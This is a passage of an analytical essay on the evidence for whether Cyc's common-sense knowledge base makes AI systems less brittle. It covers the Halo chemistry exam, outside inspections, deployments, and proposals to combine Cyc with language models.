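Davis guessed that the evaluation would need four or five specialists, each working several months over about two years, perhaps four or five consultants, and a couple of months' work from someone at Cycorp. That is a small fraction of the 2,000 person-years that went into Cyc. If coverage turned out to be low, there would be good reason to doubt that Cyc makes other programs less brittle, but high coverage would not prove that it does.

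Nobody appears to have carried out the plan. Davis's list of his papers, *Surveys and commentary*, marks the proposal as unpublished. Parts of what he wanted do exist. Jarrold had already described Cycorp's internal tests, which in 2001 included about 200 nightly checks that Cyc could still do what it had done before. In their last months, these checks found at least one new problem a day on average, so adding knowledge evidently could break things that worked. Cycorp's 2021 overview for customers also explains the design of the knowledge base.

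Davis later examined CycIC, a set of questions generated from Cyc to test other AI systems. In *Question templates in the CycIC training set* (2020), he found 639 questions about what time someone returned a missed call, one of them repeated word for word eight times. He concluded that the questions mostly illustrated a huge classification of things and "a random collection of inference techniques". Because the set was designed to test other systems, it may not represent the best that Cyc can do.

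In 2025 Davis led a panel at the workshop on which Chaudhri and colleagues based their paper. They still saw a need for public test sets and suggested that researchers might develop them together with Cyc.

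## Controlled tests of Cyc on unforeseen questions

The closest thing to a controlled test of Cyc on questions its builders hadn't seen was a chemistry exam. Vulcan, a company founded by Paul Allen of Microsoft, began the Halo Pilot in 2002 as a first step towards a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would contain much of science and answer new questions about it. Vulcan paid three teams to encode the same 70 pages of a chemistry textbook in knowledge bases over four months, then gave their systems the same exam.

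Cycorp, one of the three teams, had a great deal of general knowledge to build on. SRI International, a Californian research institute, worked with the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing, and brought a small library of general concepts such as events, roles and physical quantities. Ontoprise, a German software company, started from scratch. The teams also differed in many other ways.

### The Halo exam

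Vulcan chose chemistry partly to avoid other hard AI problems. The 70 pages cover quantities in reactions, reactions in water, and chemical equilibrium, none of which requires interpreting diagrams or reasoning about uncertainty. This made the subject a better test of specialist reasoning than of common sense.

1. Vulcan gave the teams the textbook pages and 50 sample questions.
2. After four months it locked the three systems away on identical servers, so that nobody could add any more knowledge.
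3. It then released 100 new questions. The teams had two weeks to translate them from English into their formal languages, and a committee checked whether the translations added or left out information.
4. Vulcan's staff ran the systems, and three chemistry professors marked the results independently. Each part of a question could earn up to one point for the answer and another for an explanation in English.

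The questions resembled those on the Advanced Placement test, which American high school students take to earn college credit. There were 50 multiple-choice questions, 25 detailed-answer questions with 80 graded parts, and 25 free-form questions with 38 graded parts, for a total of 168 parts.

*A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry* (Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2004) shows how SRI's system handled a question about what sodium azide, the compound that produces the gas in airbags, breaks down into. The system classified the reaction more and more narrowly until it reached a law it could use. It derived that the oxidation state of sodium changes from 1 to 0, so this is an oxidation-reduction reaction. It also classified sodium azide as a binary ionic compound, and the reaction as the decomposition of such a compound. A law about these decompositions then gave the products, sodium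 and nitrogen gas, so the system didn't need a rule written specifically for airbags.

### The scores

UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* reports that all three professors ranked SRI's system first and that the results were statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. The table's figures for the other questions are calculated from the totals and the multiple-choice scores, so those for Ontoprise and Cycorp are approximate.

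| Part of the exam | Graded parts | SRI | Ontoprise | Cycorp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50 | 70% | about 70% | just over 50% |
| All other questions | 118 | 39% | about 33% | about 31% |
| Whole exam, answers | 168 | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Whole exam, explanations | 168 | 36% | 32% | 24% |

Barker and colleagues estimate that SRI's 49 per cent corresponds to a 3 on the Advanced Placement scale of 1 to 5, enough for credit at some leading universities. They acknowledge the comparison is rough, because the real exam covers the whole syllabus and deducts points for wrong answers.

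Cycorp lost some multiple-choice points because of how its program chose answers. The program first looked for a proof that one of the five options was right. If it found none, it tried to prove options wrong and returned whichever were left. Sometimes it returned two or more letters, which earned no points. The other teams chose between the two methods themselves. Ontoprise's engineers, for example, did so as they translated each question.

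Cycorp's procedure was more general, and leaving two possible letters is at least more honest than giving one wrong letter. But wrong answers carried no penalty, so Cycorp would have scored better by picking one of the remaining letters at random. If it had matched the others' 70 per cent on this section, it would have gained about 9 points and finished with about 42 per cent of the total, close to Ontoprise but still well behind SRI.

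The explanation scores are weaker evidence about brittleness. Cyc could turn any step of a proof into English automatically, whereas the other teams wrote templates by hand for the steps they considered important. The professors rarely found mistakes in Cyc's explanations, but they complained that trivial steps obscured the chemistry. Some explanations were more than 16 pages long.

### Beyond the syllabus

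Vulcan designed the free-form questions to go somewhat beyond the 70 pages, and some required a little common sense. One question was why pure water conducts electricity poorly when tap water conducts it well. The textbook explains that dissolved ions carry the current, but a program also needs the fact that tap water contains dissolved minerals, which people could guess from the scale left in a kettle.

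SRI clearly led the free-form section with 35 per cent. Cycorp had scored slightly higher than SRI on the detailed-answer questions, so its lower combined score on these two sections must be due to the free-form questions. Under the Breadth Hypothesis, the team with the most general knowledge should instead have done better relative to the others as the questions moved away from the syllabus.

The organisers and teams were surprised that Cycorp did no better, given Cyc's thousands of concepts and its expressive language. By their count, Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, yet Cycorp could not show any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge. They thought its engineers might have been unable to use what was already in Cyc.

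The free-form section had only 38 graded parts, so chance alone makes the difference between the two systems uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points either way. Several parts could belong to the same question, which adds to the uncertainty. The result therefore can't reliably show the size of SRI's lead, but it does count against any large advantage for Cycorp.

Ontoprise's difficulty with these questions was more basic, in that it struggled to express them in its formal language at all. *Ontology-Based Query and Answering in Chemistry* (Angele, Moench and colleagues, 2003), by the company's own team, reports that it could express 100 per cent of the multiple-choice questions and about 90 per cent of the detailed-answer questions, but only about 20 per cent of the free-form ones. SRI's scores fell more gradually, from 70 to 42 to 35 per cent. The questions also got harder from one section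 to the next, so the scores reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity and are not clear evidence of graceful degradation.

SRI's system had some general knowledge from its library and Ontoprise's had none, so the difference between their results fits the Breadth Hypothesis better than Cycorp's result does. Perhaps a small library that engineers understand well is more useful under a deadline than a huge one. But SRI also had professional chemists on its team, which could explain the difference from Ontoprise just as well.

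### Where the systems lost points

Before the exam, the participants classified the ways a knowledge system can fail. Afterwards they tried to find the cause of every lost point and match it to one of these types. For Ontoprise, the largest group was modelling errors, where the engineers had entered chemistry wrongly or left it out, followed by unexpected types of question. SRI's team also blamed modelling errors, along with assumptions that didn't hold for every question.

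| Type of failure | Example | Team |
|---|---|---|
| False knowledge | "Only positive ions can be Lewis acids" | SRI |
| An assumption that doesn't hold | Ionic equations were supposed to concern chemicals in solution, but one question was about a chemical heated to 300°C | SRI |
| An unexpected type of question | The system could calculate a solution's pH from the strength of an acid, but couldn't work backwards from the pH | Ontoprise |
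| No suitable way of reasoning | What is the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and the 3 in 3HNO₃? | All three |
| A slip | A typing error stopped a rule from producing an explanation | Ontoprise |

Common-sense knowledge might have prevented the second failure. Water normally boils at 100°C, so a chemical at 300°C is unlikely to be dissolved in it. A program with that fact could have flagged the assumption. Lenat and colleagues had hoped Cyc would give expert systems this kind of help.

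Common sense seems less likely to have helped with the others. The false statement about Lewis acids came from engineers who didn't know enough chemistry. Ontoprise's pH rule tied a piece of knowledge to one use, which is the weakness McCarthy saw in expert systems. On the HNO₃ question, all three systems had enough information to work out the difference but no method for comparing two things and describing how they differ.

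Another question that defeated all three teams concerned phenol, a very weak acid. It asked for the pH of an extremely dilute solution, whether the value was acceptable, and what might explain it if not. The usual shortcut for a weak acid is

[H⁺] ≈ √(Kₐ × C)

where [H⁺] is the concentration of hydrogen ions, Kₐ measures the strength of the acid and C is its concentration. With the numbers in the question,

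[H⁺] ≈ √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

pH = −log₁₀[H⁺] ≈ 7.4

Pure water has a pH of 7 and acids have lower values, so the result is impossible for an acid. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions that water itself supplies. They make almost no difference in stronger solutions, but here they outnumber those from the phenol. Including them gives a pH of about 6.97.

A program that applied the shortcut would have failed much as MYCIN did with cholera, by using a reliable method just outside the conditions in which it works. Unusually, the question prompted the system to check its own result. To do so, a system would need to represent both its methods and their limits. The systems could not reflect on their own reasoning, which the UT-Austin team considered one of their most intriguing shortcomings.

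### Run times

Ontoprise's system was the fastest and Cycorp's by far the slowest. All three teams later improved their systems and ran the exam again.

| Team | Official run | Run after improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Ontoprise | 2 hours | 9 minutes |
| SRI | 5 hours | 38 minutes |
| Cycorp | over 12 hours | about 27 hours |

The organisers attributed part of the gap to the size of Cycorp's knowledge base, since more knowledge gives the engine more paths to search. Cycorp's official time also reflects a memory leak that crashed the server. After a restart, the system ran until Vulcan's time limit expired. The later run took 27 hours, so the official run may have ended with some questions unfinished, in which case the crash lowered Cycorp's score.

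### How much of Cyc took the exam

Cycorp's entry, OpenHalo, contained only part of Cyc. It consisted of the 6,000 concepts then in OpenCyc, 8,000 more from the full knowledge base, and 1,000 new ones for the pilot. Judging by the sizes published for 1995 and 2006, the 14,000 older concepts were probably between 6 and 14 per cent of Cyc's vocabulary. A significant fraction of the 8,000 were used to produce explanations in English.

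Much of Cyc's common sense may therefore have been absent, so the result can't show how the full system would have done. A larger portion would have given OpenHalo more knowledge to draw on in the free-form section, but it would probably also have slowed a system that was already running out of time.

### Other differences between the teams

SRI's four chemists spent about six person-months on the project. They condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws, and later reviewed the system's output. At Cycorp and Ontoprise, knowledge engineers wrote everything themselves, and both teams later said they would use subject experts if they did it again. SRI's lead could be due to better chemistry content and have little to do with general knowledge.

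The teams also used the sample questions differently. SRI started from them, worked backwards to the knowledge it needed, and then looked for more questions of the same kind. Cycorp started with the textbook, to avoid fitting its knowledge too closely to the samples, and later had to re-engineer much of that knowledge. Ontoprise also began with the textbook, and its system at first covered only about 30 per cent of the samples, rising to about 70 per cent after more work on the knowledge base. This suggests that practising on the right kinds of question beforehand helped a great deal, and that the exam partly measured how well each team had prepared for its format.

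Translating a question into formal language requires understanding it, and on this exam people with expert training did the translating. One question described methane gas reacting with oxygen, which Ontoprise's engineer translated as "burn methane". The committee was concerned that the engineer had added knowledge the question left out, but it found few serious cases of this kind. Because people did all the translating, the exam couldn't test whether a system could match the English questions to the right symbols, which was Gunning's main doubt about Cyc.

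*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) lists the hand translation among the pilot's limitations. It also notes that the pilot covered a small part of one subject, which left open how well the methods would work elsewhere.

### Why the pilot was not an ablation

The pilot compared three systems that differed in their engineers, inference engines and translations as well as their general knowledge. An ablation would have isolated the effect of general knowledge by running OpenHalo with and without it and keeping everything else the same. Cycorp could not have deleted all 14,000 older concepts for this test, because the definitions of the new chemistry concepts rely on some of them. It would have had to keep those and remove the rest.

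Even so, the pilot bears on Lenat's question about how far a user would get with something simpler. Ontoprise's system, which had 41 chemistry concepts and 345 axioms for answering questions, outscored Cycorp's on an exam in a narrow, technical subject. That result is compatible with Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle, which already held that specific knowledge matters most within a specialty. The free-form result is harder to reconcile with their position, but it rests on a few dozen marks and tested only a fraction of Cyc.

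### Using Cyc to reject answers

In 2002 and 2003, IBM's question-answering system, PIQUANT, used Cyc for a narrower task: rejecting implausible answers. Suppose someone asks for the population of Maryland, and a text search finds a sentence about 50,000 animals of some species living there. The number is the right kind of answer, but a program with even approximate figures for the population of an American state can reject it. This resembles Panton and colleagues' check on the car-loan application, and it uses common sense to catch an error that nobody has to predict in detail.

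Such a check concerns robustness directly. It is also easier to evaluate than OpenHalo, because one can switch it off and leave the rest of the system unchanged. But the number of rejected answers is a poor guide to its value. In an invented test of 500 questions, suppose Cyc rejects the first choice 20 times, and 19 of those answers really were wrong. The system then gives its second choice, which is right in 5 of the 19 cases. It has gained five right answers and lost one:

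(5 − 1) / 500 = 0.8 percentage points

The change would barely affect an accuracy score. If the system instead declined all 20 questions, it would avoid 19 errors and lose one right answer. Cyc can only help in this way on questions where it has some knowledge of what a plausible answer looks like, so the benefit also depends on how many of those questions come up.

### Building on Cyc's vocabulary

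DARPA had already spent $34 million on a three-year programme called High Performance Knowledge Bases, which ended in 1999. Its organisers quoted the Breadth Hypothesis with approval and argued that nobody could trust a system without common sense. They gave the example of a program that schedules heavy-lift helicopters but has no knowledge of evacuations. If many people suddenly have to leave, the program is useless, whereas one with a little common sense might schedule the helicopters to carry them.

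One of the programme's tests involved a fictional crisis between Iran and Saudi Arabia. The developers received about 100 sample questions and a set of templates, such as "What risks would [a country] face in [taking an action]?" The templates could produce billions of different questions, so nobody could prepare an answer to each one. The organisers also changed the scenarios during the evaluation. This was a reasonable test of flexibility, but the developers had seen the types of question in advance, which can make a test much easier, as Ontoprise's trouble with the free-form section shows.

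Researchers also used the programme to study whether existing knowledge makes a new knowledge base quicker to build. *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) describes how a group at SRI built a knowledge base for the crisis questions over two years, starting with roughly 3,000 very general terms derived from Cyc.

Converting the terms to another format was easy and took only a small fraction of the time. The engineers also had to understand how Cyc's builders had organised the terms, using a graphical browser and extensive documentation, and then decide which parts to take. Someone who wants the relation *biologicalMother*, for instance, also needs the concepts of animal and female animal, and the more general concepts to which those belong. The group wrote an algorithm that starts with the terms an engineer has chosen and adds everything they depend on, directly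 or indirectly. They proved that the resulting "slice" supports every conclusion about the chosen terms that the original did. A method like this could also have helped to strip OpenHalo down for an ablation.

They used the slice only in the second year. In the first, they took only the names of the terms and the accompanying documentation, not the formal definitions, so a count of reused terms would exaggerate how much of Cyc's knowledge they used that year.

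Combining knowledge bases took further work. SRI and a group at Stanford had represented one party supporting another, for example in a terrorist attack, in different ways. People from the two groups had to meet and choose whether to treat "supporting a terrorist attack" as a type of event or "supports" as a relation between an action and an attack. Both groups had started from the same general terms, but these evidently didn't settle how to represent more specific things.

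Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999), in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, studied reuse in the programme's first year. They found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others, and that several factors affected how much developers used it. But a high rate of reuse doesn't necessarily save much time, because finding and understanding a suitable term also takes time. Measuring the time saved would require a similar team to do the same job from scratch.

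Barker and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 per cent of SRI's chemistry knowledge base for the Halo Pilot was reused content. The representations of properties and units of measurement were especially useful. Angele and colleagues report that Ontoprise used two person-years of work, while each of the other teams used four. SRI's own breakdown adds up to 28 person-months, or about two and a third person-years. On either figure, SRI's entry took more work than Ontoprise's, even with SRI's existing library. SRI's system also scored higher, so some of the additional work may have gone into quality.

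### Letting experts write the knowledge

DARPA's next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, tried to speed up knowledge entry by having experts enter their subject themselves, using special tools, instead of explaining it to a knowledge engineer. An evaluation used about ten pages of a biology textbook and a set of questions that did not come from an independently established exam. SHAKEN, a system from this programme, became the basis of SRI's Halo entry.

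The pilot gave Vulcan good reasons to continue in this direction, because engineers who didn't know chemistry had caused many of the errors and each team's work had cost about $10,000 a page. At that price, encoding a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million. For the next phase, Vulcan chose AURA, another system by SRI, Texas and Boeing. Experts in physics, chemistry or biology entered knowledge after about 20 hours of training, and other people learned in four hours to ask the system questions in simplified English.

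AURA's users start from a library of general concepts, such as attaching, penetrating and physical objects, and draw diagrams that the system converts into logic. AURA also fills in details that experts tend to leave out. If a user marks two drawings of a water molecule as the same molecule, AURA assumes that their matching parts are the same too. The assumption doesn't follow logically and can be wrong, but Gunning and colleagues report that mistakes are rare and that the feature made the system much easier to use.

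These tools concern the speed and cost of building a knowledge base. They could make programs less brittle indirectly, because an expert who finds a false statement about Lewis acids can correct it without waiting for an engineer.

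## What outside inspections and real deployments show

Visitors and customers ask questions that a system's builders did not plan for, so their experience of Cyc could show how brittle it is. Little of that experience is on record. In an essay on *Yuxi on the Wired*, Yuxi Liu (2025) pieced much of it together from old talks, press reports and web pages that Cycorp had taken down.

### Pratt's visit in 1994

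Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, visited the Cyc project in 1994, when it was ten years old and had about half a million rules. He brought a list of questions. Finney (2001), in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a mailing-list message about Pratt's report, writes that Pratt hardly used the list because the questions were obviously far beyond the system. Pratt found gaps in much simpler knowledge.

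| Cyc had | Cyc lacked |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

Cyc had no assertion that food and drink are normally separate. Someone could have added one in minutes, and Cyc could then have concluded that rice and cheese aren't drinks either. But if such a basic statement was still missing after ten years, the builders probably had no reliable way to find gaps.

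Most of these gaps would have left Cyc without an answer, which is a fairly safe way to fail. Liu repeats a story of a worse failure from the project's early years, in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Cyc's knowledge base included the fact that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid, but nobody had entered that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape.

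Finney thought Cyc's coverage was less than a third of what Lenat's reports had led Pratt to expect. One visit can't establish that figure, because a visitor who finds one gap tends to look for others nearby, and even a random sample would have to be much larger. If Cyc had failed five of ten randomly chosen questions, its true failure rate could have been anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. The knowledge base has also grown to more than 25 million assertions, so its builders may have filled all the gaps long ago. A second visit with new questions could have shown whether gaps were becoming harder to find, but Finney found no sign by 2001 that the project had invited Pratt or anyone else back.

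Cyc apparently did much better in a Pentagon test in July 1998. Its engineers and about a dozen other teams each received 300 pages of difficult material to program into their systems, which then had to answer complicated strategic questions. By Cycorp's own account, Cyc outscored all the others combined. Finney saw no conflict with Pratt's findings, because Cyc was good at combining facts once people had entered them, and the Pentagon had told the engineers which facts to enter.

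### Outsiders using ResearchCyc

Outsiders could later examine much of the knowledge base through ResearchCyc. *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Cox, 2005) investigated adding ResearchCyc to a Stanford program that judges whether one piece of text follows from another. For example, "Ann is hungry" follows from "Ann is starving", but a program needs the information that starving people are hungry to infer this. Cox considered the crucial question to be recall, meaning how often ResearchCyc contains enough information to complete an inference.

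Recall is a demanding measure because one missing fact can block a whole inference. Suppose a knowledge base contains 90 per cent of the facts that everyday inferences need, and the gaps are scattered at random. An inference that needs five facts will then succeed only

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

of the time. A knowledge base can therefore seem nearly complete when someone checks single facts and still fail often on questions that combine them.

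Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran (2010), in *Usability of upper level ontologies*, used ResearchCyc as a case study of how easily people can use a very general classification of concepts. In a passage that Liu quotes, they describe how hard it is to find the right microtheory. The microtheory for clothing belongs under the one for manufactured objects, which belongs under more general ones. But ResearchCyc also listed every microtheory directly under the most general one, which made the levels in between hard to see. Even a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to choose the right microtheory. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down.

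This finding is about the people who use Cyc. It doesn't measure how often Cyc gives wrong answers, though users' mistakes can cause them. If someone puts a rule about ordinary clothing in a microtheory that also covers spacesuits, Cyc may apply the rule where it doesn't hold. If the microtheory is too narrow, Cyc won't find the rule in other situations where it applies. A study of brittleness would have to count the misplaced assertions and the wrong or missing answers they cause.

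### Clinical queries at the Cleveland Clinic

The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, used Cyc to find patients for medical research. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives an example of a request: "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." A pericardial window is an opening that a surgeon cuts in the sac around the heart.

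Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues described the system in a 2010 paper, *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries*. In Liu's account, a query went through four steps.

1. The researcher typed a request about heart surgery or a related procedure in fairly formal English.
2. Cyc looked for keywords, familiar phrases and grammatical patterns. It used medical knowledge and common sense to correct its reading of the request, and then offered fragments of a formal query.
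3. The researcher clicked on the fragments that matched the intended meaning. Cyc joined them into a complete query, which the researcher could still edit.
4. Cyc ran the query and returned the answer along with its chain of reasoning.

The third step is a good safeguard because it lets the researcher correct Cyc's misreading of a request before any results come back. But the researcher is then supplying some of the common sense, as doctors did for MYCIN, so the system's successes don't show how well Cyc would have handled an unusual request on its own.

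Lenat reported in a 2019 presentation that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5 per cent of the knowledge base, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already there. If that is right, Cyc's engineers saved themselves a great deal of writing. But the figure doesn't show how many queries would have failed without the older knowledge. In a chain of reasoning that uses 20 assertions, 19 of them old, the old ones might include "surgery is a medical procedure" and "a patient is a person", which a database built only for heart surgery could do without.

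Cyc was also only one part of the clinic's system. A 2012 report described a database of 120 million simple statements, which Cyc queried after translating the researcher's English. Lenat co-wrote both this report and the 2010 paper. Liu mentions no independent evaluation and no count of misread requests or wrongly chosen patients. Missing patients would be especially hard to notice because the list would look complete.

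### Intelligence and security work

American defence and intelligence agencies provided much of Cycorp's income between 2001 and 2010. The best-documented result is the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008 and contained more than 200,000 assertions about terrorists, their organisations and their attacks. Analysts queried it much as the clinic's researchers queried theirs. When someone asked which terrorists could learn to make a biological agent, the answers included Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

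That is a sensible answer, but Liu doesn't report how many answers were sensible. The performance figure Liu gives is for data entry, where a lightly trained specialist could add up to 100 assertions an hour. Adding 200,000 would therefore take at least 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

Two anecdotes from a 2003 magazine article show how little single answers prove. Cyc had reportedly predicted that terrorists might send anthrax through the mail six months before it happened. It had also suggested that al-Qaeda might attack the Hoover Dam with 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives. The dam is in a desert, far from the sea, so common sense should have ruled this out. The suggestion did little harm because analysts could ignore it. To judge the anthrax prediction, one would need to know how many scenarios Cyc produced, since one success would be impressive among 20 but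 of no practical use among 20,000.

Other projects left even less evidence to assess. US Strategic Command tried CycSecure, a tool for finding weaknesses in computer networks. Total Information Awareness, a government surveillance programme, gave Cycorp $9.8 million in 2003, partly for a system to identify calling patterns among possible terrorists overseas. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (Metz, 2016) reports that the National Security Agency also used Cyc to look for terrorist threats in international communications. Missed threats and false alarms would both be serious in this work, but Liu found no detailed account of these systems' results.

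### Lucid and commercial customers

Around 2015 Lenat and a longtime collaborator, Michael Stewart, began selling Cyc through a new company called Lucid. Lenat told MIT Technology Review that part of the reason was "the doneness of Cyc", since most of what remained to be added belonged to specialist fields such as finance and oncology. Stewart, Lucid's chief executive, said the company was working with banks and other financial firms. It was also developing a personal assistant that would make fewer foolish mistakes than Siri.

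Metz reported that Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor the inner workings of its technology, and according to Liu, the bank also used it to detect insider trading. Insider trading would make a good test of brittleness because people who trade illegally have a reason to change their methods. An evaluation would measure how many trades Cyc flagged, what share of those proved to be illegal, and how many illegal trades were discovered some other way. Liu cites no such figures from Goldman Sachs, Lucid or Cycorp.

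Liu's list of other uses includes these:

| Customer | When | What Cyc was for |
|---|---|---|
| Lycos, a search engine | Until 2001 | Working out which meaning of a search term the user intended |
| GlaxoSmithKline | Before 2001 | Cleaning up data, probably a thesaurus of drug and health terms |
| US Department of Defense | From 2014 | A game in which children learn arithmetic by teaching a simulated pupil |
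| A semiconductor manufacturer | Undated | Finding the causes of manufacturing faults |
| An oil company | Undated | Predicting breakdowns at pumping stations |

The design of some of these systems limited how much unexpected input they met. In the arithmetic game, children choose from replies that Cyc has generated and can't type their own. This makes the game more reliable, but it avoids the problem that Cyc's common sense was meant to solve. The pumping stations would be more informative, since a breakdown eventually becomes obvious whether or not the system predicted it.

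### Liu's verdict

Liu concludes that every known commercial use of Cyc relies on standard methods from expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, and does much the same job as services from companies like Oracle and IBM. Cycorp's own people have described the business similarly. In 1993 Guha and Lenat expected Cyc's most promising short-term uses to be fairly "mundane", such as smarter spreadsheets and better access to databases. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Cycorp's speaker called it "the last surviving large expert system company".

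One former employee, whom Liu quotes from an online forum, suspected that some customers would have done better with software designed for their problem, and wasn't sure that the extra 10 per cent or so that Cyc offered was worth the complexity. According to the same discussion, programmers stayed up late to hand-code answers for the next day's demonstration, and Lenat then believed Cyc had derived them from general principles. These recollections are anonymous, and Liu calls them unverified rumours. If they are accurate, even a successful project could owe little to common sense, and an answer hand-coded for one demonstration could easily fail on a slightly different question.

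However, Liu worked mainly from descriptions of the software, and two programs that do the same job with similar methods can still respond differently to an unusual case. For example, a standard data-integration tool might accept a record in which someone started work before being born, while Cyc might reject it. Liu's survey therefore undermines the idea that Cyc's customers were buying a new kind of intelligence, but it can't rule out that Cyc made ordinary software somewhat less brittle.

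Liu also estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. The drop could mean that existing knowledge was making new knowledge easier to add, as Lenat had predicted. But Liu points out that business rules a customer has already written down are much easier to formalise than common sense, and that most industries become cheaper with practice. The estimates are also hard to reconcile with Liu's totals of $200 million and 30 million assertions, which give an average of about $6.70 per assertion. That is more than either estimate, so either assertions cost far more in the years the estimates leave out or some of the figures are wrong.

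### Why customers might have paid

Cyc's defenders can point out that organisations have paid for it for decades. *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996) lists Apple, Kodak, Microsoft and the Department of Defense among the early sponsors. According to Lenat, Cycorp has always been profitable and has never taken on debt. Government agencies provided about half its revenue in the decade to 2005, but since 2016 all of it has come from commercial work, according to Liu. Customers with other options would hardly have kept paying for the software if it were useless.

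Cyc's customers may have valued it for reasons unrelated to brittleness, though. In its overview for customers, Cycorp stresses that machine learning needs large amounts of training data and can't explain its results. A bank that has to justify its decisions to a regulator might buy Cyc for its explanations alone. Most customers also judge software mainly by routine work. If one request in a thousand is unusual, a system that fails on every unusual request can still handle 99.9 per cent of the total, and the customer may well renew the contract.

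Confidentiality could reasonably explain some of the missing results. Hospitals can't publish patients' records, and intelligence agencies rarely disclose how well their methods work. Cycorp's handbook for its engineers, which Liu recovered, describes a part of the knowledge base that had to stay inside the company, in some cases because of non-disclosure agreements with customers.

### What missing evidence can show

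A missing result is evidence against Cyc only if someone would probably have published it had Cyc done well. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if Cyc helps) / P(silence if it doesn't)

Here "helps" means that Cyc makes programs substantially less brittle. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that Cyc helps, or odds of 1. All the numbers in the table, including these, are invented.

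| Missing result | Chance of silence if Cyc helps | Chance of silence if it doesn't | New probability that Cyc helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates at an intelligence agency | 95% | 99% | 49% |
| A score on a public test of common sense | 40% | 90% | 31% |

The agency's silence is almost no evidence about whether Cyc worked, because the agency would have said nothing in either case. The missing test score matters more because confidentiality can't explain it. Lenat often called the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what words like "they" refer to, a touchstone of real understanding, but Liu found no score for Cyc. Cycorp did publish papers, but far more of them covered ways of putting knowledge into Cyc than the results Cyc produced. Liu wrote to ask the company whether it had tested Cyc on standard benchmarks and received no reply.

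How much this silence counts as evidence depends on how much Cycorp wanted to impress outsiders. An anonymous commenter, catpolice, whom Liu counts among the former employees, wrote that Lenat saw little point in spending resources on people who weren't potential investors. If so, Cycorp might not have published even a good score. Raising the 40 per cent in the table to 80 would leave the probability that Cyc helps at 47 per cent, close to its starting value.

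A poor Winograd score could also have reflected trouble with English more than a lack of common sense. Liu found only four published examples of Cyc translating English sentences into its formal language, all of them simple, such as "Bill Clinton sleeps." In 2006 Panton and colleagues reported that a system for collecting facts from text produced correct sentences about half the time. A program that mistranslates the puzzle can't use its knowledge about police and demonstrators. People could avoid this problem by translating the questions by hand, as they did in the Halo Pilot. Cycorp could have published such a test without revealing anything about its customers.

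Because confidentiality hides failures as well as successes, the absence of a publicised disaster at a bank or hospital is no evidence that Cyc degrades gracefully. Some relevant results may already exist, since Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus wrote in 2015 that several organisations had evaluated Cyc privately without publishing their findings. If the Cleveland Clinic kept records of its queries, they could also show, without identifying patients, how often researchers had to correct Cyc's first reading of a request, and whether corrections became more common as requests became less like earlier ones.

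## Does explicit common-sense knowledge make learned models more robust?

In 1995, Lenat guessed that most applications would eventually draw on several sources, including Cyc and neural networks. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc might work with a large language model.

They call the language models of the time brittle. ChatGPT answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether Romeo dies during the play, it replied that there was no way to know. It also wrongly answered a question about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Each example is a single reply from a model that much stronger ones have since replaced.

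### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI would need. Several are forms of reasoning, such as deduction, induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation. The system should also understand words like "every" and "some", follow nested beliefs and hopes, and model what other people know. It should explain its answers, weigh arguments on both sides, follow explicit ethical principles, and be fast enough for its task, with the language, perception and knowledge the task requires. The three abilities most relevant to brittleness are revising a default conclusion when new information contradicts it, keeping track of the context in which a statement holds, and knowing the limits of its own knowledge.

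Their main example of Cyc's reasoning is about a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc can argue that they are by combining six rules: a daughter is one of your children, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, seeing an event tells you who did what, the accomplishments of people you love make you happy, and happy people smile. Each rule is true only by default. If each held 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together in

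0.95⁶ ≈ 74 per cent

of cases. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can go wrong in this way, and suggest that logic and language models check each other. People might distrust a language model's claim if no logical argument supports it, and distrust a logical conclusion if hardly anyone has ever written anything like it. But people seldom write common sense down, and unusual situations leave few written traces, so the check on logic could reject sound conclusions in the cases where Cyc is supposed to help most.

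The paper proposes five ways to connect the systems.

| Use | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Rejecting falsehoods | Cyc looks for reasons to doubt what the language model has written |
| Training | Cyc derives millions or billions of everyday truths, and developers train future language models on them |
| Translation | The language model turns English into CycL, and Cyc repairs the result and adds it to the knowledge base |
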